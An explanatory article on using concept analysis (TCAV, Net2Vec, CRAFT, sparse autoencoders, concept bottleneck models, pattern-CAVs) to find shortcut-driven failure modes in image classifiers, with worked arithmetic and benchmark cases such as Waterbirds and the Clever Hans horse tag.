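# Using concept analysis to find the failure modes of neural networks, globally and locally

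## How can a network score well and still fail systematically?

Concept analysis is a family of methods for finding which human-understandable properties a neural network represents internally and how they affect its output. One use is to look for faults that an ordinary accuracy test misses. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe. For images, concepts include whole scenes ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects such as a leg, materials, textures and colours.

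Most of the networks in this literature are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image, scores each label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. It computes these scores through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activations, which feed the next layer. People can read the input pixels and the output scores, but the activations in between have no names. A pedestrian detector may well represent "leg" in its activations, even though it has no output for legs. Concept analysis tries to link such properties to the activations, often by finding a direction in one layer's activations (a concept vector) that corresponds to the property.

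Training adjusts the network until it gives the right labels for a large collection of labelled examples. Developers then test it on examples they held back. If those come from the same source as the training examples, as they usually do, a high score means that the network does well on similar examples. Developers can't tell from the score which features of the images the network uses.

### Shortcuts and averages

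A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but does not define the class. Water in the background is good evidence that a bird is a waterbird, but a sparrow over a lake is not one. Researchers also call this a spurious correlation, and they call reliance on such a cue Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse from around 1900 that was said to count but was responding to its questioners' facial expressions.

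*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the signature, but a larger sample of wild birds will still show waterbirds more often near water.

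A network may use the background even when the bird is visible, partly because the training data consist of images and labels, and nothing in them specifies how to get from one to the other. The survey also cites simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on whichever predictive cue is easiest to learn, and noise. If the proper features are noisier than the shortcut, the shortcut can be the better predictor in the available data.

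Some arithmetic shows how well an average can hide the result. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. In 950 of them the shortcut is present and points to the right label, and the network gets 98% of these right, or 931 images. The other 50 lack the shortcut, and there the network gets 40% right, or 20 images. Overall it is right on 951 images, which is 95.1%. Now test the same network on a set with equal halves. Its accuracy is the midpoint of 98% and 40%, so 69%. In general, if a share $p$ of the images carries the shortcut,

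$$\text{accuracy} = 0.98\,p + 0.40\,(1-p),$$

and the headline figure depends as much on $p$, a property of the test set, as on the network.

A failure mode is a kind of input that can be described and on which the model errs systematically, in this case "images without the shortcut". The 50 images that share it form an error slice, which makes up 5% of the data and accounts for 30 of the network's 49 errors. Someone who looks through those 49 errors without knowing about the shortcut has to notice what 30 of them have in common. Researchers have built grouping methods to automate that step. Some of these use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space, so that a program can measure how close a photograph is to a phrase such as "a bird on land". The standard measure of such failures is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which is 40%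 in this example.

Developers miss this flaw because they usually choose between candidate models on a validation set, another portion of the data that they keep out of training. Suppose a rival network ignores the shortcut and gets 94% right with or without it. On validation data with the same 95 to 5 mix, the flawed network would score higher, with 95.1%. Using ten times as many validation images would not help, because it would only make the 95.1% estimate more precise. If the validation set were split equally between images with and without the shortcut, the rival would score 25 points higher.

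Breaking accuracy down by group would expose the fault, but only if the developer already suspects the shortcut and has labelled the images for it. If every validation image contains the shortcut, there is no second group to compare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that training, validation and test data commonly share the same correlation. When they compared repair methods, they also found that validation sets contain so few minority images that model selection becomes unreliable even when the groups are known. An accuracy of 40% measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

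### Three benchmark datasets

To study this fault in a controlled setting, researchers need data with a known shortcut. Much of the work on concept-based diagnosis uses the same few datasets.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird, and its background shows either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

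For validation and testing, they deliberately put half of each kind of bird on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They warn that a typical validation set would not be balanced this way. Tuning a method on the Waterbirds validation set therefore gives an advantage that a practitioner with skewed data lacks. The average test accuracy they report weights the groups by their training proportions, so it matches what a test set with the same skew as the training data would give.

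CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, contains a correlation between hair colour and gender that nobody introduced deliberately. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and the dataset's existing male/female annotation as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%, show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues kept the official split because they could not produce more images of blond men.

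A ResNet50, a standard image network, trained in the ordinary way on each dataset reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. So the training errors didn't reveal the weakness either. It appeared only on new images, as a gap in accuracy between groups.

Colored MNIST is more artificial. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made it from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in four steps:

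1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. The shape of the digit now predicts the label only 75% of the time.
3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other.
4. Reverse the relation in the test data, where the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

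A network that relies only on colour would score between 80% and 90% in training and 10% on the test data. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and its scores were close to these. A version given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test data.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Source of the correlation | Accuracy on the usual mix | Accuracy where the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
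| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | planted | 97.3% | 60.0% (worst group) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | already in the photographs | 94.8% | 41.1% (worst group) |
| Colored MNIST | low or high digit | colour | planted, reversed at test | 87.4% (training data) | 17.1% (test data) |

The difference between the two planted correlations affects how to read later results. In Waterbirds, the species determines the label, so a network that recognised every bird would beat one that relied on background, even on the skewed data. A repair therefore need not lower average accuracy. In Colored MNIST, colour is the better predictor during training, and no model that ignores it can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy, so a successful repair has to lower the training score.

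### Two cases outside the benchmarks

The best-known documented case concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models that both did well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years as a public test of image recognition. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the input pixels. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, and the shares add up to the score. A heatmap shows these shares as colours over the image.

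For a photograph of a horse and rider, one model's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner giving the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the images were downloaded automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, and that neither the organisers of the challenge nor its participants noticed this for many years.

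Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The second model's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the first model's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the second model switched from "car" to "horse". This is strong evidence that the second model relied on the tag, because its output changed both when the tag was removed and when it was added.

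The model that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. The neural network focused on the horse, but the same study found that it used the padding at the image border to recognise aeroplanes.

The other case comes from medicine, and its evidence is of a different sort. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays counted as positive, at the NIH 1.2%. The network that they trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a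 model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The drop could have many causes, and the Indiana set held only 39 positive cases. Results from the first two hospitals are more informative. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. It scored higher on the two sets combined than on either one, as one would expect if it was partly sorting X-rays by hospital. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

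*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, reports results for a controlled version. When the pneumonia rate in the training data was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' X-rays but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

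The study by Zech and colleagues makes a good case that the pneumonia network exploited differences between hospitals, but it does not establish which visible cue the network used. Delzer and Bender, like others who retell the case, go a step beyond the evidence when they say the detector based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the images. The heatmaps in the preprint do highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but they come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. That network was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and hardly depended on the token, since on average about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

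### One output or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, such as why the model output "horse" for a particular photograph. A global explanation describes behaviour over a class or a dataset, such as what the model generally relies on when it outputs "horse". In the horse case, a local explanation, the heatmap of a single tagged photograph, was enough to raise suspicion about the tag. But four out of five horse photographs had no tag, and an auditor who opened one of those would have found nothing in the corner. The pneumonia evidence is global. It shows that hospital differences mattered over thousands of X-rays, but not whether a particular patient's score came from the lungs or from the hospital.

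Another limit of heatmaps, even when one examines many of them, is that they don't show which feature of a bright region the network responded to. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a gull afloat on the sea as a waterbird, and the heatmap is brightest along the line where the belly meets the water. The network may have responded to the outline of a swimming bird, which would be a sound reason. If it responded to the texture of ripples instead, it will probably misclassify a gull in a forest. If it responded to the colour blue, it may also misclassify a landbird against a clear sky. The same pixels are bright in all three cases. The horse tag was easy to diagnose because that corner of the image contained little else to respond to.

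Schwalbe points out that heatmaps are local and don't show how a network encodes things internally. To distinguish the three accounts of the gull, we have to find out whether the network represents outline, ripples and blue as separate properties, then change one while keeping the others fixed and see how this affects the output.

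## How is a concept located inside a network?

An analyst can use two approaches to find out whether a bird classifier represents ripples separately from blue. She can collect photographs that contain ripples and look for what their activations have in common. Or she can use an algorithm to break the activations of many photographs into recurring parts, then study the photographs in which a part is strong and decide what it represents. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, call these approaches supervised and unsupervised. Both examine a network that is already trained, but a developer can also train a new network with the concepts built in.

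The most obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron or, in a convolutional image network, a single filter. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, producing a coarse grid of responses called an activation map. Early work paired each concept with the one filter whose map matched it best. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue that a network usually needs far more concepts than a layer has filters. In AlexNet, an early image network, they found a filter that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows alike. Most later methods therefore represent a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of all the neurons or filters in a layer.

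### Testing a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector. To get one for "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $a$ in one chosen layer. Each picture is now a point in a space with one axis per neuron.
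3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ and outputs "striped" when the result is positive, so its boundary is the set of points where $w \cdot a + b = 0$. For any two points $a$ and $a'$ on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives $w \cdot (a - a') = 0$, so $w$ is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary. A step along $w$ also raises $w \cdot a + b$ more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The concept vector $v$ is $w$ divided by its length. With two neurons and $w = (3, 4)$, the length is 5 and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

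If the classifier separates new pictures well, the layer carries information about stripes. The network may still make no use of that information. To test for use, Kim and colleagues measure whether the score for a class, say "zebra", rises when the activations move a tiny step along $v$. Let $h_k(a)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$ from the activations. The sensitivity for one input $x$ is the directional derivative

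$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

where the gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score rises with each neuron's activation. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's inputs for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of inputs of class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs of class } k}.$$

Here it is for five invented zebra photographs and the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$:

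| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| 5 | (−4, −2) | −2.4 − 1.6 = −4.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, but the average sensitivity is only 0.06 because the fifth photograph's negative value nearly cancels the rest. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues chose it because it is easy to read, and mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. The fifth photograph may be the most interesting one for someone looking for failure modes, but the score doesn't show how negative its sensitivity is.

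Any collection of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Scores consistently below 0.5 also pass, and mean that the concept tends to lower the class score. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test.

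An analyst can replace the random pictures with pictures of a rival concept. Training the classifier on ripples against plain blue surfaces gives a vector that points from blue towards ripples, which is closer to what the analyst needs for the gull photograph. Kim and colleagues call this a relative concept vector. They applied such vectors to two widely used image networks and found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Female" mattered for the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its labels.

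The TCAV paper also tests the method in a case where the right answer was roughly known. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom, and varied how often the word matched the picture. They then removed the captions. A network that kept its accuracy must have been using the picture. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. Cucumbers are the better test because the networks differed in how much they relied on the picture. The TCAV score for the picture rose along with accuracy without captions. When 50 people judged heatmaps from two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

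In a medical example closer to a failure mode, a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This fits the errors, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. Nobody changed the model to see whether the errors went away.

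Because TCAV uses derivatives, it can overlook concepts that act only in combination. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of exclusive or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. This function can be written as $f = c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$. Its derivative with respect to $c_1$ is $1 - 2c_2$, which is $+1$ for inputs that contain only the first concept and $-1$ for inputs that contain only the second. If the class consists of equal numbers of these two kinds of input, the first concept's TCAV score is 0.5, which indicates no effect, even though the output depends entirely on the two concepts.

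### Finding where in the image the concept is

A concept activation vector comes from labels for whole images. Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi developed at about the same time, uses images in which people have outlined the concept, and learns to reproduce the outline. For each filter $k$ it first sets a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of the filter's responses exceed, so each filter is either on or off at each position. It then learns one weight $w_k$ per filter and computes

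$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the activation map, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Positions where $M$ exceeds one half form the predicted mask. That happens exactly where the weighted sum is positive. With three filters weighted 1.2, 0.5 and −0.9, a position where the first and third are on gets 0.3 and belongs to the mask. One where the second and third are on gets −0.4 and does not.

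Training adjusts the weights to reduce the pixel-by-pixel error, and errors on the concept's pixels count more when the concept is small. The trained weights form the concept vector. The measure of success is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover.

Fong and Vedaldi tried this on 682 concepts in AlexNet. The learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. Performance in the fifth layer peaked at about 8 filters for object parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The combination did worse mostly for concepts with few training images (often between 10 and 100) or for very small objects, which covered less than 1% of the image on average. This matters for diagnosis because a shortcut can be a small object, like the copyright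 tag in the horse photographs.

According to Lee and colleagues, nearly all supervised methods for analysing trained image networks still built on these two linear models in 2024. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) used both models to compute vectors for concepts such as "wheel" in two object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects. It also included a variant that takes the direction from the correlation between activations and concept labels, because the normal of a classifier can also pick up distracting signals.

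### Extracting concepts by factorisation

People won't collect example pictures of a concept they haven't thought of, such as the copyright tag, but *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no concept examples. It starts with all the images that the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong. Fel and colleagues stress this choice because an analysis of only correctly classified images could miss biases and failures. They cut the images into patches, enlarge each patch to the normal input size, and record its activations in one layer. These activations form a table $A$ with a row for each patch and a column for each neuron. The method assumes a layer that replaces negative values with zero, so $A$ has no negative entries.

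Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

The squared double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the sum of the squared differences over all entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. The analyst picks the number of concepts in advance.

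Take four patches, three neurons and two concepts:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}}_{A}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{U}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}}_{W^\top}
$$

The first concept is the pattern $(2, 1, 0)$ and the second is $(0, 1, 3)$. The second patch has twice as much of the first concept as the first patch, and the fourth patch has both. The middle neuron is part of both concepts, so neither could have been identified from that neuron alone. For a new image, the concepts stay fixed and the algorithm solves only for the amounts. For example, activations of $(2, 3, 6)$ contain one part of the first concept and two of the second. Real data never fit this neatly. The factorisation is also generally not unique, and the standard algorithm may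 stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

The algorithm returns only numbers, so a person has to name each concept by looking at the patches with the largest entries in its column of $U$. For the class "chain saw" in ResNet50V2, a version of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues interpreted six concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. An analyst who had to list concepts to test would probably not have included jeans.

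When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of patches where it is strongest and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. To test whether the concepts make sense to people, Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five patches, four from one concept and one from another of the same class. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. After the second factorisation, the figures were 75% and 67%, though the difference for experts was not statistically significant.

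CRAFT also replaces the derivative with a broader measure of importance, the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and feeds them to the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variance in the output when only that concept's random number changes, divided by the total variance. The index includes the concept's effect in combination with others, so it would detect the exclusive-or case. But the rebuilt activations may be unlike those of any real image.

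In one test, the concepts extracted by CRAFT helped people recognise a simple bias in a model, but not understand harder errors. Participants saw a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then had to predict its output on new images. For a biased husky-or-wolf classifier, those given CRAFT explanations were right about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those given none. In a second task, telling red foxes from kit foxes, which was meant to represent complicated failure cases, the CRAFT group scored about 52% and the group without explanations 60%. None of the other explanation methods clearly helped on that task either.

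### Sparse autoencoders

The search for $U$ and $W$ is a form of dictionary learning, an older family of problems in which the goal is to write every data point as a combination of entries from a learned list. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main extraction methods are variants of dictionary learning. An earlier method, ACE, sorts image segments into clusters, which amounts to allowing only one non-zero entry in each row of $U$. A patch that shows a blade against a tree trunk then has to go in either the blade cluster or the trunk cluster.

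A sparse autoencoder uses a much longer list but permits only a few entries at a time. It is a small network that an analyst trains on the activations of a larger one, while the larger network stays fixed. In the basic form that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, applied to image networks, it has two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

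The encoder turns the activations $a$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, the features. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder adds up one direction for each active feature to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

that is, the squared rebuilding error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the features' sizes.

The second term leads training to give a recurring combination of activations its own feature. Suppose two neurons often fire together with activations $(2, 2)$, and every feature direction has length 1. Two features, one for each neuron, can rebuild this exactly with values of 2 and 2, for a penalty of $4\lambda$. A single feature that points along the diagonal can do it with a value of 2.83, for a penalty of $2.83\lambda$. Olson and colleagues also tried a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the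 $k$ largest features for each input.

*Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders to work from the early 2010s that trained them directly on images and found features such as edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied them to the activations of language models to separate features that share neurons. The method needs only activations, not labels, and takes far less computation than training the original model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to interpret a feature, by finding the inputs on which it is strongest or by changing the activations along its decoder direction and observing the effect. *Position* uses "feature" for a dimension of the autoencoder and "concept" for what a person can put into words, and many features match no single concept.

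Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of DINOv2, a large image model, and looked for features that fire on nearly every ImageNet class in some broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 features, 479 covered more than 99% of a category's classes, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original dimensions. The autoencoders clearly find structure that the original dimensions don't show, but fewer than one feature in a thousand met the threshold. Many of the others may still be meaningful, because the test only used categories of objects. A feature that perfectly detected water behind the subject, for example, would not have counted.

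Repeatability is another weakness. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared several dictionary methods on four models and found that small changes to the training data could change a sparse autoencoder's features considerably. Older dictionary methods were more stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately. The paper's remedy is to require every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Without a constraint like this, an auditor who repeats the analysis on slightly different images may not find the suspicious feature again.

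### Building the concepts in

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network whose intermediate layer has one neuron per concept, so there is no need to search for the concepts afterwards. One part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image, and a second part, $f$, predicts the label from those predictions alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer and adding a term for the concepts to the training loss. Every training image then needs concept labels as well as the usual label. For knee X-rays, they used 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs, to predict the severity of arthritis. For photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

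*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways to train $g$, which predicts concepts from an image, and $f$, which predicts the label from those concepts. The independent scheme trains $f$ on the true concepts, the sequential scheme trains it on the predictions of an already trained $g$, and the joint scheme trains both parts at once with a weight $\lambda$ on the concept errors. On X-rays, all three were about as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly better. On birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the images, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%.

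To intervene on a concept, a user overwrites its predicted value and recomputes the output. Suppose that $f$ is $0.5 + 1.0 \times \text{spur} + 0.8 \times \text{narrowing}$, and that $g$ predicts 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing of the joint. The severity is then $0.5 + 0.9 + 0.16 = 1.56$. If a radiologist sees that the spur is a flaw in the picture and sets its value to 0, the severity falls to 0.66. In an experiment by Koh and colleagues, replacing two of the ten predicted signs with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. But when joint training put very little weight on concept errors, the same correction made the predictions slightly worse, because the neurons no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

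Lee and colleagues describe a less visible case, concept leakage, in which the concept neurons jointly carry extra information that helps predict the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced concept predictions back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

A concept bottleneck does not prevent a network from learning shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so an attribute is less closely tied to one background than a species is. But their error on the attributes was about twice as high as on the normal photographs, which suggests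 that the background influenced these predictions as well.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposes synthetic benchmarks for such models and limits how many concepts a user may correct per input. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the intermediate layer is a written caption, which a text classifier takes as input. Adding one typical concept of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy on the 20 most misclassified classes by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The experimenters had to know the correct class to choose the concept, so the gain shows that the classifier responds to edits but doesn't show that a user who doesn't know the class could correct as many errors.

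### What each approach needs and can miss

| Approach | What people supply | Training required | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector, TCAV | example images for each concept | a linear classifier | concepts nobody tested, effects that depend on other concepts |
| Net2Vec | outlines of each concept | one weight per filter | concepts nobody tested, small or rare ones |
| Matrix factorisation (CRAFT) | names for the results | a factorisation for each class | concepts beyond the chosen number, or absent from the chosen images |
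| Sparse autoencoder | names for many thousands of features | an auxiliary network | concepts that it splits, merges or finds only in some runs |
| Concept bottleneck model | concept labels for the training images | the whole model | anything outside the list, including what leaks through it |

Labels chosen in advance make a concept easier to recover. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an ordinary bird network to predict the 112 attributes and got 9.3% wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. But a test of named concepts can find only concepts that someone thought to test for. Kim and colleagues knew to test for captions because they had added the captions to the pictures. The organisers of the PASCAL challenge could have computed a TCAV score for "copyright tag" only if they had already noticed the tags. Yeh and colleagues add that concepts chosen by people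 may simply reflect what they already believe about the model.

Extraction moves the human judgement to the end, where someone has to recognise the tag among the patches or features, possibly with the help of a program that uses CLIP to suggest names. Yeh and colleagues propose a check on whether a set of concepts, however obtained, leaves something out. They reduce each input to its concept scores, train a small network to rebuild the activations from these, and let the rest of the original model predict the label. The completeness score is

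$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}},$$

so 1 means that the concepts recover all of the model's accuracy and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

A low value suggests that important concepts are missing. A high value is less reassuring because, like test accuracy, it is an average over the data. Suppose that a two-class model is right on 951 of 1,000 images, and that leaving out one concept makes ten of those predictions wrong. The completeness is then $(0.941 - 0.5)/(0.951 - 0.5)$, or 0.98, even if those ten images are exactly the ones on which a rare shortcut determines the prediction.

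## Does a concept vector mean what its label says?

An analyst who trains a vector on pictures of ripples will call it "ripples", even if it responds to open water in general. A high TCAV score for "ripples" would then lead her to diagnose the wrong fault. Researchers usually guard against this by checking the accuracy of the linear classifier, or probe, that produces the vector. If the probe can tell new pictures with ripples from new pictures without them, they take the vector to represent ripples. But even a perfectly accurate probe can point in the wrong direction.

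### Accurate, but pointing the wrong way

Take a layer with only two neurons. When the concept is present, it adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations. Something unrelated, say the brightness of the photograph, adds a multiple $d$ of $(1, 1)$. With $t = 1$ for pictures that contain the concept and $t = 0$ for the others, the activations are

$$a = t\,(1,0) + d\,(1,1) = (t+d,\; d).$$

Six pictures are enough to show the problem:

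| Brightness $d$ | Concept absent | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

The first neuron can't separate the two columns, because the values 1 and 2 occur in both. But subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $(t + d) - d = t$, which is 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present. A probe with the weights $(1, -1)$ is therefore always right, and only multiples of these weights cancel the brightness completely. Yet the probe's vector lies 45 degrees away from $(1, 0)$, the change that the concept makes. The concept doesn't affect the second neuron, which the probe uses only to cancel brightness.

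If each neuron also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the brightness has variance $s^2$, and everything is normally distributed, the probe's best weights are proportional to $(\sigma^2 + s^2,\; -s^2)$. They are close to $(1, 0)$ when brightness varies much less than the noise and close to $(1, -1)$ when it varies much more.

This can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose the rest of the network computes a class score of $a_1 + 2a_2$. Adding the concept raises the score by 1 in every picture, but the derivative along the probe's vector is $(1 - 2)/\sqrt{2} = -0.71$. The TCAV score is therefore 0 instead of 1, and the analyst concludes that the concept lowers the class score. Repeating the procedure with fresh random pictures, as Kim and colleagues do, would not reveal the mistake if those pictures also vary in brightness, because the sign would be wrong every time.

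Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reply by turning the regression around. A probe predicts the label from the activations. They predict each neuron's activation from the label, and use the slopes as the vector:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} \;\propto\; \sum_x \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t(x) - \bar t\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over all pictures. They call this a pattern-based concept activation vector, or pattern-CAV. When the concept is simply present or absent, it points along the difference between the two average activations. In the table above, the averages are $(2, 1)$ with the concept and $(1, 1)$ without it, so the vector is $(1, 0)$, as it should be.

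To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts whose true direction they could measure. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds with exchangeable parts. For each image, the true direction is the difference in activations between the versions with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the probes' vectors. The probes were better at separating images with the concept from those without it, so choosing between the two methods by accuracy would have meant picking the worse vector each time.

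The remedy works only if the distractor is equally common in both sets of pictures. If the pictures with the concept are also one unit brighter on average, the difference between the averages becomes $(1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)$, and the pattern-based vector now includes brightness. The probe's vector is still $(1, -1)$, so neither method recovers $(1, 0)$.

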